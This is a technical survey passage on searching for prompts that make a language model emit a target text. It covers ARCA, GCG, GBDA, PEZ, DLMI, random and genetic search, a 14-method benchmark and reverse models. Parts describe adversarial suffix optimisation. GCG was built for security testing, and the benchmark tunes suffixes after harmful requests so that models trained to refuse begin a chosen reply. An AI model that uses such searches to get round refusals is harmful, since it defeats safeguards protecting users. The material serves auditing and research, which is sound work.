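ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent, dates from 2023. Jones and colleagues designed it for a more general problem than inversion, in which the investigator can describe an output without knowing its words. An auditor might want a French prompt that GPT-2 continues in English, whatever the English is. The search therefore has to write the prompt q and the output a together. It maximises

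φ(q, a) + λ log P(a|q)

The auditing objective φ scores how well the pair fits the description. In the French example, it adds up, token by token, how likely the prompt is to be French and the output to be English. The second part, weighted by λ, pushes the search towards pairs where the model would produce the output from the prompt. For inversion, φ is 1 if the output equals the target and 0 otherwise. The output then stays fixed, and the search only has to raise P(a|q).

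When the output can change too, a plain gradient is not enough to choose its tokens. A token's embedding affects log P(a|q) only by helping to predict later tokens, and the last output token has none after it. The gradient with respect to its embedding is therefore exactly zero, and every token in the vocabulary gets the same estimate. The choice of last token still matters, since "Charles Darwin" is far more probable than "Charles soup". The gradient omits this difference because it comes from looking up a different entry in the distribution that the model has already computed after "Charles", not from the effect of the input embedding.

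Earlier output tokens have a milder form of the same problem. The gradient reflects how well a token leads to what follows and ignores how well it follows from what came before. ARCA gets round this by splitting the log-probability. If v is the candidate for position i of an n-token output, then

log P(a|q) = log P(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, v | q) + log P(aᵢ₊₁, …, aₙ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, v)

This applies the product rule again, with the text split after v. The first term, called the autoregressive term, can be computed exactly, because one forward pass over the text up to position i gives the probability of every possible v there. Computing the second term exactly would take a separate forward pass for each v, so ARCA estimates it with gradients. At the last position there is no second term, so the ranking uses exact probabilities, apart from any contribution from φ.

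Averaging the gradients is ARCA's other change. HotFlip and AutoPrompt take the gradient at the current token. ARCA puts k random tokens v₁ to vₖ in the position instead, computes a gradient at each, and ranks the vocabulary by

(1/k) × Σⱼ e_v · ∇g(vⱼ)

where g now stands for the part of the objective that needs estimating. Jones and colleagues conjecture that this makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate for distant tokens, since the line no longer depends on the slope at a single point. The k gradients can share one backward pass, because the copies of the text, each with a different random token, go through the model as a batch.

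A full run starts from random tokens and repeats the following steps, going through the positions in order:

1. Put 32 random tokens in the current position, one per copy of the text, and average the gradients.
2. Take the dot product of the average with every token's embedding. For an output position, add the exact autoregressive term.
3. Compute the true objective for the 32 highest-ranked tokens.
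4. Put the best of them in the position.
5. Stop if greedy decoding from the prompt gives the output and φ is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise go on to the next position.

The run fails if it completes 50 sweeps without meeting the stopping rule. Both values of 32 were the largest that Jones and colleagues could reliably fit in memory.

Step 4 of the pseudocode doesn't compare the best candidate with the current token. If all 32 candidates are worse than the current token, the search still accepts the best of them and the objective falls. This may sometimes help the search escape a local optimum, but it means that "ascent" isn't a strictly accurate name.

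Both of Jones and colleagues' methods for making prompts more natural fit into this procedure. The search never updates the positions of a fixed opening such as "She said", and the fluency term, the prompt's average log-probability per token, becomes part of φ. As with the output's log-probability, the gradient of this term for a prompt token reflects how well the next words follow from it, but not how well it follows from the previous ones. The pseudocode applies the exact correction only to output positions, so a search that follows it as written ranks prompt tokens with half of the fluency information missing. The true objective in step 3 includes that half, but a word that would have fitted may already have been left off the shortlist.

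### The reversal experiments

Jones and colleagues tested inversion, which they call reversing the model, on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019, and on GPT-J, from 2021. Their targets were online comments, taken from a public dataset, that at least half of the annotators had judged toxic. Counted in GPT-2's tokens, 68 targets were one token long, 332 were two and 592 were three. They searched for prompts of two to eight tokens and ran each method five times per target, each time from a different random start.

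The filter that enforced the ban on shared tokens also rejected near matches. It ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, and it rejected longer prompt tokens that began with all but the last letter of a target token. If the target contained "Darwin", the filter would also exclude "darwin" and "Darwinian".

ARCA nearly always did better than AutoPrompt and GBDA, a method that optimises probabilities over tokens rather than the tokens themselves. On three-token targets with GPT-2, the normalised success rates, averaged over prompt lengths, were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. These rates exclude targets that no run of any method reached. When ARCA found a prompt for a three-token target, it took an average of 11.5 seconds on a single GPU.

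A method's normalised rate depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at one prompt length, at least one run from the three methods succeeded for 400 of the 592 targets, and that an average ARCA run succeeded for 232. ARCA's normalised rate is then 232/400, or 58%, while its plain rate is 232/592, or 39%. If a fourth method succeeds for 100 targets where the other three failed, an average ARCA run still succeeds for 232, but ARCA's normalised rate falls to 232/500, or 46%.

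The comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages. All three methods share the same denominator at a given prompt length, so the normalisation doesn't change their order or the ratios between them. ARCA does about twice as well as AutoPrompt on these targets with or without normalisation.

Jones and colleagues attribute that advantage to the averaged gradients, since the output was fixed and the autoregressive term therefore didn't affect the ranking. AutoPrompt had the same number of candidates (32) and sweeps (50), but ARCA did more work per update because it used 32 gradients instead of one. The extra work probably doesn't account for the advantage, since ARCA was also much faster overall. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of random locations from the benefit of more gradients.

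The gap was smaller on the senators' names. Without restrictions on capital letters, AutoPrompt succeeded in 58% of runs on GPT-2 and 50% on GPT-J, compared with 72% and 58% for ARCA. Allowing only lower-case prompt tokens hurt AutoPrompt more, lowering its success rate on GPT-2 to 30%, compared with 55% for ARCA. Famous names have many words associated with them, and perhaps a crude ranking is good enough when many tokens would work. When the restriction removes some of those tokens, a better ranking matters more.

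The autoregressive term helped in tasks where the output could vary. In the search for French or German prompts with English continuations, ARCA found pairs such as "lieu chef tenant axe", which GPT-2 continues with "to the head", while AutoPrompt found none. The term has no role in ordinary inversion, where the output is fixed, but it would be useful if the investigator cared about an answer's content and could accept several wordings.

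The experiments show that better estimates help a token-by-token search, but their targets were at most three tokens long, so they leave open whether such a search can find a prompt for a whole sentence.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The greedy coordinate gradient method (GCG) also appeared in 2023. Zou and colleagues developed it for security testing, but the algorithm is a general search for a prompt that raises the probability of a given string. In *TROPT*, a toolkit for running and comparing text optimisers, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) describe GCG as a subtle modification of AutoPrompt that has since led to a growing number of variants.

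AutoPrompt and ARCA pick a position first and then look for the best token to put there, while GCG considers swaps at every position. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position of the prompt, and the search uses it to shortlist k tokens for each position. It then builds a batch of candidate prompts, each made by copying the current prompt and replacing the token at a random position with a random token from that position's shortlist. The search runs the model on the whole batch, keeps the candidate that gives the target output the highest probability, and repeats the process from there with a fresh gradient.

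In the Beagle example, suppose that the shortlists have two tokens each:

- for "Beagle", "HMS" and "Which";
- for "lamp", "guild" and "naturalist";
- for "voyage", "sailed" and "island".

There are six possible swaps. A batch of four might contain "HMS lamp voyage", "Beagle guild voyage", "Beagle naturalist voyage" and "Beagle lamp island". The search picks the one with the best exact score, which would probably be "Beagle naturalist voyage". Another random draw might leave that prompt out, in which case the search makes a smaller improvement and may test "naturalist" in the next round.

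Spreading the tests across positions prevents any one position from using up a whole round. If "Beagle" is already the best first word, AutoPrompt uses k forward passes testing replacements for it and gains nothing. GCG uses about a third of its batch on that position and the rest on the other two. A longer prompt gives GCG more places to find an improvement, but the same batch covers a smaller share of the possible swaps. With ten positions and 100 tokens on each shortlist, there are 1,000 possible swaps, and a batch of 200 tests at most a fifth of them.

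Bhargava and colleagues used GCG in their experiments on which tokens a short prompt can make a model produce. It was the best of their methods for prompts of four tokens or more. For prompts of one to three tokens, they got better results by building the prompt backwards, one token at a time. Their search therefore used the backwards method for lengths one, two and three, then GCG for lengths four, six, eight and ten.

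### How short a prompt can be

Gradient search can find prompts for longer targets when the model has already memorised them. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation word for word. They divide the number of tokens in the quotation by the number in the prompt, and count the quotation as memorised if the ratio is above one, since the information missing from the prompt must be stored in the model's weights.

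The MiniPrompt procedure starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If GCG succeeds, MiniPrompt starts again from a random prompt one token shorter. If it fails, the next prompt is five tokens longer and the number of steps goes up by 20%, because longer prompts usually take longer to optimise. The result is an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, since GCG may have missed a shorter one.

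In one case they asked the chat version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to "Give me a famous quote" and let the search add tokens after the request. Adding two tokens, "Iron imper", made the model reply with the saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". The added text makes no sense to a reader, but "imper" is how the quotation starts, so the search had found the beginning of the target and the model supplied the rest from memory.

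With Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, MiniPrompt found prompts shorter than the target for almost half of the famous quotations tested. It found no such prompts for random strings of 3 to 17 tokens or for sentences from news articles published after the model was trained.

The random strings are a weaker test than they seem. Possible strings of a given length vastly outnumber shorter prompts, so even a perfect search would almost certainly have found nothing. The news sentences are a better test because they are sensible English, and short prompts for some of them could conceivably exist.

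Schwarzschild and colleagues then replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients. It found slightly worse prompts, but the pattern across the quotations, random strings and news sentences stayed the same. This suggests that much of GCG's success comes from trying many single-token swaps and keeping the best, however the candidates are chosen. They compared the lengths of the prompts found, which doesn't show how much time the gradient saves.

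The gap between ARCA and AutoPrompt suggests the opposite, since the quality of the estimates made a large difference there. The small shortlist may partly explain this. Thirty-two tokens are only 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a search that tests so few at each position depends heavily on the shortlist including the right ones.

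## Searching in continuous space, and choosing a search method

ARCA and GCG keep a prompt made of real tokens throughout the search and use the gradient only to choose which tokens to try. A second family of methods puts a vector that need not match any token, or a weighted blend of tokens, at each position of the prompt. These methods follow the gradient in small steps, then convert the result back into tokens. Small steps suit the gradient because it is accurate only near the current point, and each step can adjust every position at once. The conversion can fail, however, because the vector that works best may not be near any token that works.

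### How rounding can undo the gain

In the earlier invented prompt "Beagle lamp voyage", the search was looking for a better word than "lamp" for producing "Charles Darwin". Suppose a continuous search starts at the embedding of "lamp" and climbs to the point (2.2, −1.1), where "Charles Darwin" has a log-probability of −0.4, or a probability of 67%. No token has this embedding, so the search takes the token with the nearest one.

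| Token | Embedding | Distance from (2.2, −1.1) | Log-probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| guild | (2.8, −1.5) | 0.72 | −7.2 |
| naturalist | (1.4, −0.6) | 0.94 | −1.6 |
| captain | (1.6, 0.4) | 1.62 | −4.1 |
| lamp (start) | (0.2, 0.1) | 2.33 | −6.0 |

Rounding gives "guild", and the probability falls from 67% to 0.07%, which is lower than the 0.25% the search started with. "Naturalist" would have given 20% but is slightly further away. Training used only the embeddings of real tokens, so the model's output at a point between two tokens may not resemble its output at either of them. In a ten-token prompt, rounding makes ten such errors at once.

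Using a distribution over tokens instead of a free vector doesn't solve this by itself. The model receives the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings, and a blend of 57% "guild" and 43% "naturalist" is almost exactly (2.2, −1.1). Picking the more probable token again gives "guild".

### GBDA

One remedy is to show the model something close to whole tokens while the search is still running. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built GBDA on this idea. Their aim was to alter a text so that a classifier would mislabel it, but the method works for any objective with a gradient. It keeps a table of scores with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. If z_k is the score of token k at some position, the model receives a blend in which token k has the weight

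y_k = exp((z_k + g_k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((z_j + g_j)/τ)

Each g is fresh random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which can be computed as −ln(−ln u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. If the search took the token with the highest noisy score, it would pick each token with exactly the probability given by the scores alone. But taking the highest score has no gradient, so GBDA uses the smooth formula above, where the temperature τ controls how close the blend comes to a single token.

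In the example, scores of 0.28 for "guild" and 0 for "naturalist" give probabilities of 57% and 43%. If the noise added to these scores is 0.1 and 1.0, "naturalist" leads by 0.62. It then gets 99.8% of the weight at a temperature of 0.1 and 65% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 100, the two words share the weight almost equally.

At low temperatures, the model sees nearly pure "guild" in 57% of the draws and nearly pure "naturalist" in the rest. The average log-probability of the target is about 0.57 × (−7.2) + 0.43 × (−1.6) = −4.8, far below the −0.4 of the fixed blend. Moving weight to "naturalist" improves this average, so the search is no longer rewarded for a mixture that no prompt can reproduce. In theory, a low temperature also makes the gradient noisier, while a high temperature gives smoother gradients, but for blends rather than actual tokens.

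*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives GBDA's full loss, which is the average over noisy draws plus weighted terms for fluency and similarity to the original text. Inversion has no original text, so the similarity term doesn't apply. After optimization, the investigator draws prompts from the distribution and keeps the best.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of GBDA. It can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, so the prompt's length stays fixed. It also needs far more scores than the task seems to require. Choosing ten tokens for a GPT-2 prompt takes 502,570 scores.

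### PEZ

PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps free vectors but computes every gradient at real tokens. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, describe the update. If ξ is the list of free vectors, Proj(ξ) the nearest real tokens, L the loss and η the step size, then

ξ_new = ξ − η ∇L(Proj(ξ))

In the example, a free vector at (2.2, −1.1) has "guild" as its nearest token. PEZ runs the model with "guild" in the prompt, computes the slope there, and applies it to the free vector. If the slope points back towards "naturalist", the free vector moves that way, and "naturalist" soon becomes its nearest token. A search that rounded only at the end would never have detected that "guild" was a bad choice.

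PEZ's weakness is that it computes the gradient at the nearest tokens but uses it to update the free vectors. While the nearest tokens stay the same, so does the gradient, and the free vectors keep moving in the same direction until one of them is closer to a different token. The new token is not guaranteed to be better, so it makes sense to keep the best prompt seen along the way. Williams and colleagues, who wanted prompts that would regenerate a given picture, ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and kept the prompt whose embedding best matched the picture's.

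### Passing distributions through the whole model

*Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (Denamganaï and Subr, 2026) searches for prompts of 10 and 80 tokens that produce 20-token targets. Its method, DLMI, uses GBDA's table of scores and Gumbel noise, with two changes.

The first is that the search learns the temperature along with the prompt, separately for each position:

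τ = ε + τ₀(1 + tanh φ)

The search adjusts φ by gradient descent. The temperature can range from ε, a small positive constant, to ε + 2τ₀, and the main version uses τ₀ = 100. At a temperature of 100, the random starting scores have little effect, so the model's first input is close to the average of its whole vocabulary at most positions.

The second change is teacher forcing. When the model predicts the fifth token of the target, it is given the target's first four tokens rather than tokens it generated, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. The gradient also doesn't have to pass through generated tokens, although the paper develops a way to do that and tests it in a version without teacher forcing.

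To make targets of varying difficulty, Denamganaï and Subr had the model generate text without a prompt, taking a token near rank k among its predictions at each step. They used five values of k from 1 to 21, with five targets for each. With k = 1, the target is close to what the model would write without a prompt, so a prompt has to do little more than avoid changing that output. Higher values of k are a better test. The earlier counting limit on ten-token prompts doesn't rule these targets out, because a narrow band of ranks allows relatively few texts. If the band held five tokens, there would be 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, possible targets, compared with roughly 10⁴⁷ prompts.

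They scored each result by the longest series of tokens, not necessarily adjacent, that the greedy output and the target share in the same order, as a fraction of the full length. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, the scores were perfect or nearly so, depending on the model. With ten-token prompts, the scores differed greatly between models. The paper lists one result per target, and the output of SmolLM3-3B (3 billion parameters) matched the target completely in 24 of 25 cases, while that of SmolLM2-135M (135 million) did so in only two. On its 20 targets with k above 1, SmolLM2-135M scored about 0.28 on average, or five or six tokens out of 20 in the right order.

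Denamganaï and Subr conclude that larger models are easier to invert, but two models from different generations are weak evidence for this. They also ran each method from five random starts, so listing one result per target may overstate how well the method works. Still, it fully matched targets much longer than those ARCA was tested on.

The prompts are unreadable. Every one in the listing has a perplexity above 140,000, and for the larger model the values range from 1.7 million to 31 million. These values exceed the models' vocabulary sizes, so the models predict the prompts' tokens less well, on average, than uniform random guessing would. Few target tokens appear in the prompts (the overlap is well below 20% for every method), so the search was not simply copying the target into the prompt.

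GBDA, which uses a fixed temperature, did barely better than REINFORCE, a method that learns from the scores of randomly drawn prompts and is known for very noisy gradients. DLMI without teacher forcing did much better than GBDA, which suggests that learning the temperatures was the decisive change. It is less clear why learned temperatures help. The measured bias and noise of DLMI's gradients were about the same as with a fixed temperature of 1, and both were lower with a fixed temperature of 100. Theory predicts more bias at higher temperatures, so the usual explanation doesn't fit these results.

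The pseudocode also ends with the table of scores and doesn't specify how to choose the final tokens. The obvious rule is to take the highest-scoring token at each position. The reported outputs come from finished prompts, so converting the scores to tokens evidently did little damage on the larger model.

### Searching without gradients

Without gradients, an investigator can still propose random changes and keep the ones that help. The random search in Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit, TROPT, replaces a run of neighbouring tokens, four at first and fewer later, and tests 128 such changes per step. After 50 steps without improvement, it discards the prompt and starts again. Genetic search keeps a population of prompts, makes altered or recombined copies, and keeps the best. BEAST builds the prompt from left to right, drawing each new token from the target model's own predictions and keeping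 the 15 best partial prompts. All of these methods need a score for each candidate. For inversion, the natural score is the likelihood of the target output, which requires access to output probabilities. BEAST also needs the full next-token distribution.

For an investigator who can see only the text a model generates, Ben-Tov and Sharif list only methods that need just a score for each prompt, such as random search. The investigator has to compute that score from the generated text, for example by counting how many words it shares with the target. Many prompts will then get the same score, often zero, which leaves the search with little information about which of them is closer.

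### Fourteen methods on one budget

Researchers usually test a new search method under their own conditions, so the published success rates are hard to compare. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 methods the same task and the same amount of computing. Each method searched for 20 tokens to add after a fixed instruction so that the model would be as likely as possible to begin its response with a given text. The instructions were all harmful requests, so the resulting ranking of methods may not generalise to other kinds of prompts. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each method ran 45 times on each model (15 instructions, each from three random starts), with at most 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per run, roughly as many as one run of GCG in its original form uses.

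They ranked the methods in each run by the best score reached, then averaged the ranks. A method that came first in every run would have a mean rank of 1, and differences below 1.48 are too small to be statistically reliable. PAL came first with a mean rank of about 3, followed by MAC at 3.5, GCG at 4.5 and RAL at 5. GBDA, PEZ and the beam-search methods ranked lower. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, as expected, because it uses the gradient to pick a candidate and accepts it without testing.

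PAL and MAC are both small modifications of GCG that few people use. MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, which reduces some of the noise. PAL samples candidates slightly differently and tests 128 per step instead of GCG's 512, so it can take about four times as many steps on the same budget. Only PAL was significantly better than GCG. McPAL, a combination of the two, had the best mean rank of all, but not by a reliable margin.

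RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient and only 32 candidates per step, and it did about as well as GCG. So a standard GCG run gains no more from its gradient than it could from taking more steps that each use less compute. PAL ranked about two places above RAL, which suggests that the gradient does help when the settings are right, although the two also differ in the number of candidates.

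The ranking of the methods depends somewhat on the budget. At a third and a tenth of the full budget, the ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.91. At a thirtieth, the correlation was 0.58, and the beam-search methods moved up because they make fast progress and then stall. They are also designed to stop after writing 20 tokens, which in some cases takes less than a tenth of the full budget. This partly explains their poor final rank.

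The ranking probably holds broadly for an ordinary target, such as a sentence about Darwin, with GCG's relatives ahead of GBDA, PEZ and HotFlip, though the order among the leaders may change. The methods still maximise the probability of a fixed text, and none of them uses what the text says. Ben-Tov and Sharif also repeated the comparison on a very different task, moving a passage's embedding towards those of certain search queries, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. But in their first comparison the methods searched only for an addition to a fixed instruction, on models trained to refuse it. In inversion, the search can change the whole prompt, and the model usually hasn't been trained to refuse the target.

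This comparison doesn't include DLMI, and Denamganaï and Subr didn't run GCG or its relatives. A rough count suggests that the methods are worth comparing. At Denamganaï and Subr's settings, DLMI takes 2,048 steps with eight noisy draws each, which makes 16,384 gradient computations. A standard GCG run of 500 steps makes about 256,000 forward passes. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computing as a forward pass, DLMI would use less than a fifth of the computing that GCG does on texts of the same length.

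### Where the search begins

In TROPT's comparison, all the methods that start from a complete prompt started from random tokens. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) studied the effect of a better start in a search with a different goal. They looked for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. A feature is one of thousands of directions in the model's internal state, identified by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. ADAPT begins with a beam search that grows several groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves the prompts with single-token swaps, taking candidates from the gradient about half the time and from the model's predictions the other half. Prompts in different groups don't compete, which keeps one early success from displacing the rest.

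On 486 features, ADAPT got a stronger response than GCG in 70.4% of cases and a stronger one than BEAST in 84.0%. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different features, which explains why a hybrid could beat both. GCG did better in the model's early layers and BEAST in the last ones. ADAPT also beat EPO, an evolutionary version of GCG, in 78.6% of cases. Cardoso and colleagues attribute EPO's weaker results to its population quickly filling with minor variations of one prompt.

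They also ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult features from two fixed starts, one a text that the model had generated and the other a string of random tokens. The generated text led to the stronger response 62% of the time. That figure probably overstates its advantage, because they had picked these two starts for having the best and worst averages in an earlier run that included the same features. Luck also affected the results. Runs from the same start typically varied over a range equal to 20% of the strongest response known from ordinary text, so several short runs may work better than one long run with the same total compute.

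Their check of GCG's gradient estimates is consistent with RAL's good result. Among the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by the gradient, a token's rank barely predicted whether swapping it in would help, though the largest gains were more common near the top. The estimates also undervalued many useful punctuation and formatting tokens.

Some of this may be peculiar to features. A feature that responds to a single word gives a search almost nothing to follow until that word turns up, while nearly any swap changes the likelihood of a target text at least slightly. Getting stuck may be less of a problem in inversion, but the dependence on luck and on the starting point is likely to remain. (A warm start, from a plausible prompt instead of random tokens, also affects how readable the result is.)

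### Matching the method to the access

If you have the model's weights, running PAL or MAC from several starting points is a sensible first choice, and DLMI is worth trying when the target is long and the prompt may be long too. If you have probabilities but no weights, RAL works nearly as well as GCG, and BEAST suits a very small compute budget. In the table, one gradient means one forward and one backward pass. The compute figures are the settings in TROPT's comparison, except for DLMI and ADAPT, whose figures come from their own papers.

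| Method | Access needed | Cost per step | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Weights | 1 gradient | Accepts a token that the gradient overrates |
| AutoPrompt | Weights | 1 gradient, 512 forward passes | Spends a whole step on a position that is already good |
| ARCA | Weights | 32 gradients, 512 forward passes | Misses pairs of tokens that help only together |
| GCG | Weights | 1 gradient, 512 forward passes | Gets stuck, at a point that varies from run to run |
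| MAC | Weights | 1 gradient, 256 forward passes | As for GCG |
| PAL | Weights | 1 gradient, 128 forward passes | As for GCG |
| GBDA | Weights | 10 gradients | The blend works but the tokens drawn from it don't |
| PEZ | Weights | 1 gradient | Drifts between tokens without improving |
| DLMI | Weights | 8 gradients | Partial matches when the prompt is short and the model small |
| ADAPT | Weights | 32 forward passes, plus a gradient in about half the steps | Unknown for target texts; tested only on features |
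| RAL | Probabilities | 32 forward passes | Wastes many tests on useless tokens |
| Random search | Probabilities, or text with a cruder score | 128 forward passes | Stalls when most candidates score the same |
| Genetic search | Probabilities, or text with a cruder score | 1 forward pass per new prompt | The population turns into near-copies of one prompt |
| BEAST | Full next-token probabilities | About 225 forward passes per added token | Can't revise earlier tokens, so it stalls early |

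## Training a language model to predict backwards

The searches described so far start afresh for every target output, so the quarter of a million forward passes that GCG may run for "Charles Darwin" don't help with the next target. A reverse language model, which predicts each token from those that follow it, does most of its computation during training. An investigator can then give it any ending and have it generate a beginning, one token at a time.

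### From right to left

An ordinary model builds the probability of a text from its first token onwards. A reverse model starts at the last token and works back. If R stands for the reverse model's probabilities, then

R(x₁, …, xₙ) = R(xₙ) × R(xₙ₋₁|xₙ) × … × R(x₁|x₂, …, xₙ)

Training a language model to predict backwards needs no new architecture. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, reverse the order of the tokens in each training text and train a standard transformer on the result. The model still predicts the next token, which is the previous token in the original text. As *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out, the usual training objective has no built-in direction. The network only has to be prevented from using tokens that come later in the order the researcher chose.

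The text should be reversed after tokenisation, because a tokeniser would cut "niwraD selrahC" into quite different pieces from "Charles Darwin". Suhail and colleagues, who train a reverse model for exact recovery, reverse the order of the tokens for this reason. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) uses coarser units, reversing the order of words, or of random chunks of tokens while keeping the order within each chunk. The method is meant to cure the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A".

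To sample a prompt for "Charles Darwin", the investigator does the following:

1. Give the reverse model the target's tokens in reverse order, "Darwin" and then "Charles".
2. Draw a token from its distribution for what comes before. Suppose the draw is a question mark.
3. Add the question mark to the input and draw again, perhaps getting "Species", then "of", then "Origin".
4. Stop at a chosen length, or when the model produces a marker for the beginning of a text.
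5. Flip the new tokens back into reading order.

The resulting prompt might be "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" By the product rule, the chance of drawing a prompt q this way is R(q|a), the reverse model's probability of q given the ending a. This step requires no search and doesn't use the target model.

The stopping marker lets the model choose the prompt's length only if the training data contain the marker at the true start of each text. Papadopoulos and colleagues cut their texts into slices of equal length, which is fine for measuring prediction but doesn't teach a model where texts begin.

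### Why both directions can describe the same texts

Take any probability distribution P over texts. Each factor in the right-to-left product is a ratio,

P(xᵢ|xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ) = P(xᵢ, …, xₙ) / P(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

and when the ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except P(x₁, …, xₙ). The left-to-right product gives the same joint probability by the same cancellation, so a perfect forward model and a perfect reverse model would agree on every text.

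They would still differ in which tokens are hard to predict. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like 3 × 4 = 12. A forward model has a loss of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats on each of the first two digits, because each has nine possible values (a nat is the unit of negative log-probability with natural logarithms). Its loss on the product is then zero. A reverse model starts with the final 2, which ends 12 of the 81 products, so its loss there is 1.91 nats. Its loss is 1.10 nats on the 1 before it and 1.39 on the 4, and the 3 is then certain. Both totals are ln 81, or about 4.39 nats.

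The same example is a small case of inversion. Four multiplications end in "= 12" (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3), and a perfect reverse model would write each of them a quarter of the time. That is the posterior over prompts if all 81 multiplications were equally likely to begin with.

### The gap between trained models

In practice, language models predict text slightly worse backwards than forwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on web text that differed only in reading direction. For models with 405 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens, the loss per token in English was 2.880 nats forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. In French it was 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards, a difference of 2.65%. The corresponding perplexities are 17.8 and 18.2 in English, and 16.2 and 17.5 in French.

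Papadopoulos and colleagues found that, once models were large enough, they predicted text better forwards than backwards in all eleven languages tested. The smallest English model, with 4.9 million parameters, did slightly better backwards. The gap grew with model size and context length, so the researchers suspect that long-range connections in the text cause it. They ruled out the tokeniser as the cause by spelling the French and Greek texts backwards and building a new tokeniser on the result, which did not change the gap. In an early version of the experiment, from 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the previous letter instead of the next one. They found it much harder but scored only slightly worse.

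The English gap hardly matters for inversion. At 0.022 nats per token, a ten-token prompt loses 0.22 nats, which lowers its probability by about a fifth, whereas the probabilities of competing prompts often differ by many powers of ten.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also measured a higher loss for backward prediction. They explain it by saying that the words before a token are, on average, more informative about it than the words after. That can't be the reason, because a perfect predictor's uncertainty per token, averaged over whole texts, is the same in both directions. This follows from the cancellation above, and Yin and colleagues state it themselves. The gap must come from what models manage to learn or represent.

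Papadopoulos and colleagues offer an explanation of that kind, based on the fact that some computations are much easier to do than to undo. They trained models on lines containing two primes of up to five digits, followed by their product. The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward model saw the product first, which in principle determines both primes, but its loss on the larger prime was 8.41 nats, barely better than the 8.98 expected without the product. Given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly. They argue that ordinary language may contain milder cases of this asymmetry, because people pass on ideas that are simple to follow in the order they are spoken, and the inverse of a simple rule is usually less simple.

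This affects some targets much more than the average gap suggests. If the target output is the result of a calculation, a reverse model may be unable to write the question that the target model answers easily.

*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forward and backward losses are almost identical for a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. This need not contradict the other result, since a difference of 0.76% would be hard to see on a plot of training loss. The paper also describes training separately in each direction in one place, and training a model on both directions together in another. If one model learned both, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of direction.

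They also found that more than half of the individual texts were easier to predict backwards, including a gardening article about ladybirds. A repetitive page from a software manual was easier to predict forwards. Averaged over all texts, the backward loss started above the forward loss but fell below it as the model saw more of each text. Backward prediction is therefore hard from a two-token output such as "Charles Darwin", and should be much easier from a paragraph about Darwin.

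Higher perplexity also doesn't necessarily make a model perform worse on other tasks. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), GPT-2 models trained backwards on twenty years of neuroscience papers had consistently higher perplexity than matching models trained forwards, but performed about as well on a neuroscience benchmark.

### Pfau and colleagues' beam search

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, 2023) proposed reverse models as an auditing tool in the same year as ARCA and GCG. The researchers trained a reverse model with 160 million parameters and gave it problematic strings as endings. Sampling from the model yields prefixes that are likely to come before such a string. They also used it to guide a beam search for prefixes that gave toxic statements a high probability under an ordinary forward model, Pythia-160m.

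If the target is "Charles Darwin", such a search could start with the reverse model proposing a few tokens that might come just before the name, such as "naturalist", "by" and a question mark. The forward model then scores each token as if it were the whole prompt, by computing the probability of "Charles Darwin" after it. The search keeps the best few, and the reverse model proposes a token to go before each. Every unfinished prompt is already usable, so the forward model can score it at any stage. Adding tokens on the left also keeps the words next to the answer in place, and these often matter most.

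This kind of search can discard good prompts too early. Unlike "naturalist", a question mark alone doesn't suggest Darwin, so a narrow beam scored only by the forward model may drop every question before it is complete. Keeping more prompts in the beam helps, as does including the reverse model's probability in the score.

The search takes modest compute. If the beam holds ten prompts and the reverse model proposes 20 tokens for each, finding a ten-token prompt requires scoring fewer than 2,000 candidates with the forward model, under a hundredth of what a standard GCG run needs. Somebody has to train the reverse model first, but an auditor can then reuse it for every output they want to test.

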